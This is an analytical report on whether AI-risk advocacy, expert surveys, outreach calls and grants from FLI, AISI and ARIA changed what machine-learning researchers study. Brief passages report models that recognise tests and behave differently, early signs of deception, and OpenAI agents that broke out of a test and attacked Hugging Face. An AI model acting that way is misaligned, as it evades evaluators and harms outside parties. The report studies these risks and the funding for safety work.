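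Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they don't approve the AI report this way. Line-by-line approval is slow, but a government can hardly disown a sentence it has approved. The AI report's writers have more freedom and can keep up better with a fast-moving subject, but a minister who dislikes a finding can say that the country's nominee only gave advice. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so governments can welcome it without promising anything.

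Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report gives the range of opinion instead of a single negotiated estimate. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This is fair to all of them, but a minister cannot tell from it how many experts hold each view.

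The 2026 edition describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also says that testing has become less reliable. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) notes that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and cited early signs of deception.

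Five months after the report's publication, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. This was not loss of control in the report's sense, since the company contained them, but it does make the concern about unsupervised systems in the report look well judged. The series had also reached ministers by then. Peter Kyle cited it in 2025, which is clearer evidence of use than exists for most open letters.

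### What signatories did next

Signing an open letter shows that someone was willing to state a belief in public, but it is much weaker evidence of what their laboratory works on. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, and the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* noted a few months later that he had recently launched an AI company. He and Ilya Sutskever, who had both attended the Puerto Rico conference, helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Dario Amodei, who sat on the panel that reviewed FLI's grant applications, later founded Anthropic. They might have built these companies without any conference, but their careers fit Richard Ngo's warning that raising the alarm can backfire.

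Researchers can also describe their work as safety research without changing it. After reviewing FLI's grants, Open Philanthropy became more concerned about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but described work the applicants would have done anyway.

The number of eminent names can also mislead, because an official may count one person's judgement several times. Bengio signed the letters of 2015, 2023 and 2025, convened the dialogues, helped to write the *Science* paper and chairs the international report.

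To find out whether signing had any effect, an investigator would need to compare the signatory's budget, recruitment and publications before and after, and ideally compare the changes with those at similar laboratories whose heads did not sign. The comparison should cover several years, as OpenAI's case shows. Sutskever and Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and that July the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. A check that summer would have found a changed research programme, but Sutskever, who had helped to lead the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month.

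## Surveys and interviews of machine-learning researchers

Open letters record the views of people who chose to sign them, so they are poor evidence of what everyone else in the field thinks. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has tried to reach a wider group. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of people who publish at leading machine-learning venues, using almost identical questions. It published the latest results in September 2026, but researchers had answered the survey in December 2024, well before the AI-agent incidents of summer 2026.

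### The four AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each survey. Most of the 2024 results below come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want more priority for safety research | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
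| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | About 70% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% | 10% |

The last column combines two questions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked about "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction, of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The later figures are estimates of the probability that AI advances cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

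Support for more safety research rose by 25 percentage points over the eight years, but nearly all of the increase had happened by 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a separate survey, run that autumn by researchers including Allan Dafoe and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, in which 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have more priority. Its definition of safety included making systems more robust and trustworthy, so someone who dismissed the risk of extinction could easily agree. Support hardly changed after ChatGPT and the letters of 2023, and the earlier rise is more consistent with an influence from FLI's first conferences. But AI Impacts ran its first survey a year after the Puerto Rico conference, so its figures cannot show whether researchers' opinions changed quickly during 2015, as FLI claims.

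Opinion may have changed even though the share stayed steady. AI Impacts asks whether safety research should have more priority than it has now, so a researcher who said yes in both 2016 and 2024 may want a good deal more of it than before, if the field grew in between. According to an AI Impacts post quoted by DailyAI, the share answering "much more" had risen a lot by 2023.

The median probability of extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can double the median if it brings the share answering at least 10 per cent above one half. In 2023 that share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2024 it was 51 per cent across three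 versions of the question.

The small rise in the mean could be partly due to chance. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version of the question. If about 745 people answered it in 2024, half of those who answered any version, and individual answers had a standard deviation of 23 points in both years, the margin of error on the 2.1-point difference would be about 2 points. The true change could then be anywhere from close to zero to about 4 points.

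Researchers had become more concerned, but they did not agree about what to do. In 2024, 34 per cent of respondents said a faster pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a slower pace and 29 per cent chose the current one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

### Why the surveys cannot measure persuasion

AI Impacts draws a new sample of the researchers publishing at the time of each survey, rather than following the same people, so a change in the results may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

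New entrants alone could account for a large change. If the field had tripled after 2016 and 47 per cent of the original researchers still wanted more safety research, the overall share would reach 72 per cent if 84.5 per cent of the newcomers wanted it. That is a high figure, so some older researchers probably did change their minds, but the surveys cannot show how many. AI Impacts also widened its invitations in 2023 from two publication venues to six.

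Survey forecasts suggest that when researchers changed their minds, they may have been responding to better models rather than to advocates. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2059. By October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047, and in 2024 it was 2042. Yet the median risk estimate was the same in 2022 and 2023, so researchers expected the technology 12 years sooner without, on the whole, judging it more dangerous. The forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In 2024 the same group put the date for automating every occupation at 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task.

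The falling response rate is another problem, because those who answered may not be representative. Suppose that only 60 per cent of those invited in 2024 wanted more safety research, and that 12 per cent of that group answered, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The response rate would be 10 per cent, as it was, and 72 per cent of respondents would want more safety research. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection to the 2023 survey, suspecting that many unconcerned researchers had never opened it. Some press coverage also sharply criticised the results, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

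AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it wrote individually to every author it could find, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and paid participants. About 95 per cent of those who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Its best evidence is that the median estimate was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part out of concern about the risk. This makes it very unlikely that committed safety advocates produced the 2023 result. It gives less support to the 72 per cent figure, which comes from a different question in a survey with a lower response rate.

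Women responded to the 2023 survey at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk. These biases partly offset each other, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in the journal version of the 2023 paper that most groups responded at similar rates. A more important gap for policy is that the 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

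A survey with a vague invitation is still much better than a survey of people who came to hear about the risk. At a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's mean estimate of the risk was 50.5 per cent before anyone spoke, three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

### Surveys that complicate the picture

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025. It appears to be the study of more than 4,000 people that Portfolio mentions, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. AI Impacts criticises the survey for its 4 per cent response rate, for being unclear about how it selected researchers, and for excluding a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but these are real weaknesses.

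Even so, the 3 per cent is compatible with the AI Impacts results. A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still name misinformation as a main concern, especially if extinction seems decades away. AI Impacts' respondents ranked the dangers in a similar order. In 2024, 83 per cent thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. An advocate who tells a minister that half of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe reports one result accurately, but the minister may wrongly conclude that catastrophe is what worries researchers most.

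In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find the source of their disagreement. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. The experts least familiar with such concepts were the least worried. Field divides experts into two camps, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises as people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

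Field's result suggests that explaining the concepts would increase concern, but it may instead be that people who already find the risk plausible read more about it, while those who think it silly have no reason to learn the vocabulary. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave only slightly higher estimates than the rest, which is limited support for the idea that ignorance explains the disagreement.

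Researchers have published very little specifically on British or European opinion. AI Impacts reports that respondents who took their first degree in Europe gave a median of at least 5 per cent in 2023, but many of them may now work elsewhere. In an autumn 2026 survey by the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, 50 Nordic researchers and experts were sharply divided, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called the evidence very weak, and some thought that nobody knew enough to give a number. Fifty people chosen by a newspaper are not a representative sample of the region's researchers, so claims about British or European researchers' views still depend mostly on international samples.

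The evidence from after the summer's incidents is also thin. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and almost 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development. This may be the same survey, with the researchers who wanted to stop included in the total. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of more than 9 points, so the figure of almost 40 per cent is not clearly different from the 34 per cent who preferred slower progress in 2024.

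In Cybernews's sample, 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that half of respondents in 2016 thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was probably wrong. The samples and questions differ too much to measure the change, but self-improvement is no longer an idea that most researchers who answer surveys dismiss.

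The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. Its examples of a catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, so its percentages are not comparable with estimates for human extinction.

### Ninety-seven conversations

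Field-wide surveys cannot isolate the effect of advocacy, but some advocates have recorded what happened when they spoke to researchers individually. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes paid conversations of 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom.

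The invitations asked about the benefits and risks of AI and did not mention AI safety. Gates selected the names at random, but few people replied, and Gates acknowledged that this biased the sample towards friendly people. The least sympathetic researchers may therefore never have heard the arguments.

Gates put to them two steps in the argument for loss of control: that highly capable systems would not do exactly what their designers intended, and that they would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Researchers were fairly evenly split on both. Common objections included:

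- Engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of development.
- Tests would reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone released the system.
- Designers would choose objectives that did not have these effects.
- People, or other AI systems, would supervise the system.
- Humans also have conflicting aims, and society copes.

Some researchers were more worried about people misusing AI. Most of these objections are predictions about how competently people will build and supervise AI, and few reject the argument's logic outright. They are therefore more open to new evidence than a philosophical disagreement. For example, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is directly relevant to the second objection.

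Researchers who accepted the argument did not necessarily want to work on the problem. Of 55 researchers who discussed whether they might do alignment research, 13 were potentially interested, even though Gates had tended not to ask those who rejected the arguments. Others said they had different skills and priorities, or would need to see examples of the problem in present systems. The first AI Impacts survey had found the same pattern. After reading an excerpt from Stuart Russell's case for the risk, about 70 per cent of respondents agreed that it pointed to an important problem, but nearly two thirds thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

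In a follow-up survey five to six months after the interviews, 51 per cent of respondents told Gates that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are encouraging for a single conversation, but there was no control group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed. AI also improved quickly during those months. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April, for example, and some researchers might have become more worried without the interview. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought Gates hoped to hear. "Something new at work" could mean a new research project or just reading a paper.

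Gates later tried to predict from the interviews which conversations would have lasting effects, but didn't publish the working because Gates found the process too messy. The *AI Risk Discussions* website offers 83 of the transcripts, which readers can use to check how Gates classified the answers, but not whether the interviewees changed their research.

### Calls from Arkose

Between December 2023 and June 2025, the non-profit Arkose held one-to-one calls of this kind with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals, including professors and research engineers. Its staff found about two thirds of them by direct email and the rest through referrals. On the calls, staff discussed reasons to work on catastrophic risks, suggested research close to the person's interests, and offered introductions to others in the field.

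Arkose reported that 78 per cent of these professionals said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The figure is difficult to interpret without knowing how many people answered. Arkose's earlier report covered 161 calls, and 86 people answered a question about how much they expected the call to change their involvement. If 78 per cent of those 86 had reported an effect and the call had made no difference to the other 75, the share for the whole group would be 42 per cent. The earlier question also asked for a prediction, and Gates's follow-up suggests that far fewer people change their work than say they have been influenced.

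People who accept a call about AI safety may have been about to enter the field anyway. The word "accelerated" covers such cases, since it means bringing a decision forward, but someone who would have started a month later counts the same as someone who would never have started. When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or publications, Arkose replied that privacy concerns made it hard to share specific successes, and pointed to a form that participants complete after six months.

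Arkose closed because it could not raise enough money. Several funders said it came close to meeting their standard but gave little explanation of their decisions. Arkose guessed that one reason might be fear that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off the subject. That risk is real, since a professor who has had one bad conversation may refuse the next. Arkose's published figures count people who became more involved and don't show how many it put off.

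### Technical evidence or philosophical argument

People who do this work often advise sending a technical peer with examples of real failures, rather than a philosopher with an argument about future machines. The most direct test of this advice is a 2022 pilot study in which Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, showed 28 conference authors several introductory readings and talks. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was. They preferred technical material written for machine-learning researchers, usually by someone in the field. Essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, did best, and a talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did worst.

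The sample of twenty-eight people was very small, and the materials differed in author, length, format and argument. Researchers may have liked Steinhardt's essays because the essays were technical or better written, or because they respected him. A talk by Gates, who was not an AI researcher, also did surprisingly well. In it, Gates reported what other researchers had said in the interviews. This suggests that hearing about colleagues' doubts can interest people even when the speaker has no technical standing. Researchers may also enjoy an essay without changing their minds or their work.

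The interviews give some further support for using concrete failures, because researchers who were not interested in alignment said they would need to see examples. There are many more examples to show them now than in 2022. But researchers can disagree about what the examples show. LeCun, for one, attributed the incidents of 2026 to engineering failures. Technical examples may be the best way to start the conversation, but an advocate who wants to persuade someone like him that the problem will get worse as systems improve still has to make an argument about systems that do not exist yet.

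The waiting-list trial suggested earlier for legislators would be a better test of such calls. On the same assumptions, it would need about 280 researchers, fewer than Arkose spoke to. If Arkose had made a random half of its first 280 volunteers wait six months, and had checked their publications and grant applications as well as their form answers, it could have shown funders whether the calls worked.

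## Research funding and publications

Most of the professionals who had calls with Arkose said they had become more involved in AI safety, but self-reports are a poor guide to what people work on. Grants, appointments and papers are better evidence, although researchers can relabel existing projects as AI safety work.

### What the 2015 grants produced

Open Philanthropy reported in 2017 that FLI's first grants, which followed the Puerto Rico conference, had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and that grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. The papers amount to slightly more than one per project after a year and a half, including some that the researchers would have written anyway.

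Open Philanthropy judged nine of the 37 projects promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme, and another four particularly likely to help the field grow. Even if all thirteen count as successes, they are only about a third of the total. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar anyway, and at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead too. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in its judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth.

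The largest grant to Europe was $1.5 million for Nick Bostrom's joint research centre with Cambridge, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. This was more than a fifth of the programme's money. The grant let people who already believed in the risk do more work on it, so it is not evidence that anyone changed their research direction.

The smaller British and European projects were more varied. Owain Evans at Oxford worked on inferring people's preferences from their choices while allowing for how often people choose badly. Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled which safety research to fund first and what to ask of policymakers, and gave evidence to the Commons committee the following year. Michael Wooldridge began a code of ethics for AI research, borrowing from medicine. At the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, Bas Steunebrink studied how to keep a self-modifying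 machine within its constraints as it learned. Adrian Weller at Cambridge received $50,000 for a year's work on AI agents that police other agents. *AI Researcher Adrian Weller* (Kumar, 2016) lists two workshops from that grant and no papers, though a year is a short time to publish.

Evans later specialised in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Wooldridge continued to win funding for related research. Penn Engineering's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI* lists a Professor Wooldridge, apparently the same man, for work on large language models. But both might have done this work without FLI.

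The programme reached research leaders. The presidents of two of the main AI societies, Tom Dietterich of AAAI and Francesca Rossi of IJCAI, won grants, and Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international funding. Her remark suggests that some senior researchers were already interested but lacked money, though as a grant winner she had reason to praise the funder.

### A research group at Cambridge

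Six years after FLI's grants, few universities had a group devoted to AI safety. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the grant-maker Adam Gleave wrote that only Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. He was explaining a grant of up to $200,000 to David Krueger, whom Cambridge had just appointed to its machine-learning faculty. Open Philanthropy granted another $250,000 over four years that April, according to Longterm Wiki.

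The money was for doctoral students and computers. Krueger's new department had about two graphics processors per student, which limited the experiments students could run. International students could not get most British scholarships, and Krueger had received his offer too late for many of the remaining deadlines. The grants probably made more difference to Krueger's new group than they would have to an established one. Gleave admitted that the fund's grants to doctoral students had usually brought forward a PhD the student would have done anyway.

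He also thought a university group could influence senior colleagues and recruit students from outside effective altruism, the movement through which many people had come to AI safety. The available examples support this only in part. Krasheninnikov, one of Krueger's doctoral students, had already worked with Russell's centre, so the group gave him somewhere to pursue an existing interest. Bush took a first degree in philosophy, politics and economics and a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, then worked as Krueger's research assistant. He is now a doctoral student at Oxford. In their own accounts of their careers, neither man explains what first interested him in safety.

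Krueger later became a research director at AISI and then moved to Montreal, where he has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2025, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. Krasheninnikov lists both Krueger and Rich Turner, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, as supervisors. So at least one established member of the department was supervising safety research, which is the kind of influence Gleave wanted. But a group built around one assistant professor can shrink quickly when that person leaves, and its lasting effect may come through the people it trained.

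Cambridge chose Krueger before these grants but after he had co-written several research agendas on AI safety. His appointment suggests that working on AI safety no longer disqualified a candidate, as Bostrom's colleagues had once feared it would. It does not show that any Cambridge professor had changed research direction.

### Mathematical guarantees at ARIA

Public funding came later and was much larger. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to *Safeguarded AI*, a programme directed by David Dalrymple, who had worked on AI safety at FHI before joining the agency. ARIA lets its directors design their own programmes, so the idea came from someone inside the advocates' network, and ministers did not have to accept his view of the risk before he could spend the money.

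The original plan was to let people use a powerful AI system without trusting it. If the system proposed new settings for an electricity grid, for example, it would also have to supply a mathematical proof that the settings met a written safety requirement in a formal model of the grid. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and a "gatekeeper" would block any action whose proof failed. Unlike tests, which cover only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case in the model. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the model and the safety requirement, both of which are hard to write for anything as complicated as a hospital or a city.

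In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading models had been improving faster than he expected for a year, and that companies would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to pay a special team to develop. This made such a team much less valuable to the programme, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants.

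ARIA moved £18 million to the tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* also attributes the change to a lower chance that countries would agree in time on using gatekeepers. The programme now focuses more on making society resilient. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof that it works. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on Android devices.

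A verified firewall would be useful against human hackers even if nobody ever built superintelligence. That makes the programme easier to justify and brings it closer to work computer scientists were already doing. Dalrymple acknowledged that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had funded verified software a decade earlier. The programme began with worries about advanced AI, though this might not be obvious from the new projects alone.

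### AISI's grants

AISI's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million, deals with loss of control more directly. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before, so the project greatly increased the funding available to a small field.

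More than 800 people or teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied to the fund, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI invited 101 full applications and announced 60 awards in February 2026, by which time the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other supporters include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, ARIA, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils.

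Both new and established groups won awards. AISI published three examples of winners, which are LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded; a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT; and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. All three are based in North America, so the grants do not necessarily change university departments in Britain. The UK government said the winning projects were in eight countries.

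An earlier AISI scheme, on the safety of the systems and infrastructure that use AI, gave 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each (Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*). Many went to established British groups. The AI Security Institute lists recipients including Oxford engineers studying AI agents that operate computers, an Edinburgh team working on AI guidance for investment, and Alan Turing Institute researchers studying disinformation during security incidents. Of these three projects, only Oxford's is obviously connected to loss of control.

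| Programme | Total | Awards | Average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | About $7 million | 37 | $190,000 |
| AISI, seed grants | At most £4 million (calculated) | 20 | At most £200,000 |
| AISI, Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 | £450,000 |
| ARIA, proofs for software and hardware | £22 million | 8 | £2.75 million |

An award of £450,000 can pay for a small team for a few years, which most of FLI's grants could not. But professors are unlikely to reorganise a laboratory around funding that may not continue. In February the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected to open a second round that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although other academic grants would follow.

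AISI staff designed and ran the project, and several had previously worked at AI companies or on safety research. If advocates and company heads helped persuade Rishi Sunak to create the institute, they deserve indirect credit for some of these grants. They did not have to convince the research councils first.

### The research councils and the EU

UKRI joined the Alignment Project as a partner but did not start it. Research councils mostly fund AI through competitive grants and doctoral centres, such as the one at Oxford where Bush is studying. A student there can choose a safety topic without any official deciding that safety is a priority. It is therefore difficult to judge attention to long-term AI risk from council budgets for "AI" without reading the individual projects.

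In the EU, the Commission and national governments set the topics of most Horizon Europe calls, and groups of universities and companies then compete for the funding. ELSA, the network that ELLIS researchers helped set up, was funded this way. Its subjects were respectable research topics long before politicians discussed superintelligence, so the researchers' own interests are enough to explain its creation.

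The AI Act requires the AI Office to supervise models with systemic risk, so the Office has sought outside contractors to help test them, including for loss of control. Legislation can create demand for research in this way, even if no funder had planned it. A group that helped shape the Act may therefore have affected what European researchers study without speaking to any of them. However, the contracts are for evaluations the regulator needs, and universities still choose their own academic topics.

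### How to count a safety paper

The 2024 paper in *Science* estimated that between 1 and 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. This threefold uncertainty about the field's size could be greater than its growth over several years.

FLI's first programme illustrates the difficulty. All of its projects were classed as safe and beneficial AI, but only about a third of the research summaries in its announcement mention machines at least as intelligent as people. Others dealt with errors in image recognition, the stability of financial markets, autonomous weapons or taxation in an automated economy. If 3 per cent of 100,000 AI papers counted as safety under a definition this broad, and a third of those concerned very advanced systems, the narrow count would be 1,000 papers, or 1 per cent.

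The definition of AI safety also affects the measured trend in publications. Researchers studied how to make image classifiers robust for many years without calling it AI safety. If they now add the phrase to their abstracts, a keyword search will show growth even though the experiments are the same. A fixed list of keywords from 2015 would understate growth because it would miss newer terms such as "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.

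Analysts should report numbers and shares separately. If the number of AI papers doubled while safety's share stayed at 2 per cent, there would be twice as many safety papers but no change in the field's priorities. Advocates could then cite the number as a success while critics cited the share as a failure.

A country's share of publications depends on how papers are counted. A paper with two authors in Cambridge and one in Montreal might count as one British paper or as two thirds of one. Work by Google DeepMind's London researchers can be classed as British because of where they work, or as American because of who owns the company. Britain's share of funding can't stand in for its share of research, because AISI also funds work at Yale and Stanford. The EU's share fell when Britain left because British papers no longer counted towards it, so comparisons over time have to use the same countries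 throughout.

### Persuasion, money or better models

Safety research may have grown because advocates persuaded research leaders, because new grants attracted existing researchers, or because widely used models created technical problems that people wanted to solve.

Persuasion seems to have worked better on funders than on the heads of laboratories. According to FLI, Elon Musk paid for the 2015 grants after seeing how many leading researchers had signed its letter. Dalrymple and AISI's staff were already concerned about the risk when they joined public bodies, where they had budgets to spend on it. Krueger and Bostrom are weaker examples of persuasion because both were committed to the subject before they received their grants. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, most researchers accepted that the problem was important but thought other work was more valuable at the time. A grant can lead such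 researchers to work on the problem even if their opinion of it stays the same.

The response to the Alignment Project supports the second explanation. Hundreds of teams applied, and it would be surprising if all of them had been planning alignment research before the funding became available. Bergemann and Morris, for example, are well known for studying incentives and information, and their project applies those tools to AI. But applying for a grant takes much less effort than changing careers, and some applicants had certainly worked on safety already.

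Advances in AI models explain researchers' choice of topics more convincingly than grants do. In 2015, FLI grantee Benja Fallenstein proposed building toy models of future machines because no suitable real ones existed. Ten years later, the Oxford engineers could study agents that use a computer's operating system. Krasheninnikov has published experiments on what language models retain about the order of their training data. Advances in models also led ARIA to drop part of its plan, although its director and his view of the risk had not changed.

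The explanations imply different timing. If better models were the main cause, safety research should also have grown after ChatGPT in countries and departments that received no safety grants. If money was the main cause, growth should be concentrated among grant winners and fade when the awards end. The gap after the Alignment Project's first round may provide a test of this. If persuasion was the main cause, researchers should have moved into safety research before the grants arrived and stayed afterwards, even if their other work suffered somewhat.

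### New work or new labels

Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelled research also applies to the larger programmes. Silverstein and Ganguli's project is a useful example because its new safety research is easy to separate from earlier work. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed the project's training method, which makes it easier to predict the kind of model that training will produce. AISI is paying to test the method on a larger scale and to see whether it can steer training away from misaligned results. Experiments on steering would be new safety research, but if the eventual papers report only faster or more predictable training, the grant will mostly have continued earlier work.

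An investigator could make the same comparison for other grantees. If work has only been relabelled, its titles and abstracts should use new words, but its methods, data and references should change little. New work should cite different literature and measure different outcomes. Job advertisements and doctoral topics would help too, since hiring three people for alignment research is a larger commitment than adding a paragraph to an introduction.

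None of this shows what the researchers would have done without the grant. The best available comparison is with the 41 teams that reached AISI's shortlist but did not win, because they also wanted to do alignment research and had written a full proposal. If 60 per cent of the winners and 30 per cent of the others were publishing on alignment three years later, a study of groups this size would have about an 85 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the figures were 45 and 30 per cent, the chance would be about one in three.

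The winners presumably had better proposals, so part of any difference between them and the unsuccessful teams would reflect their ability. Comparing only teams close to the cut-off would reduce this problem but leave fewer teams to study. AISI has the reviewers' assessments needed for this comparison, and could also ask the unsuccessful teams whether they found the money elsewhere.
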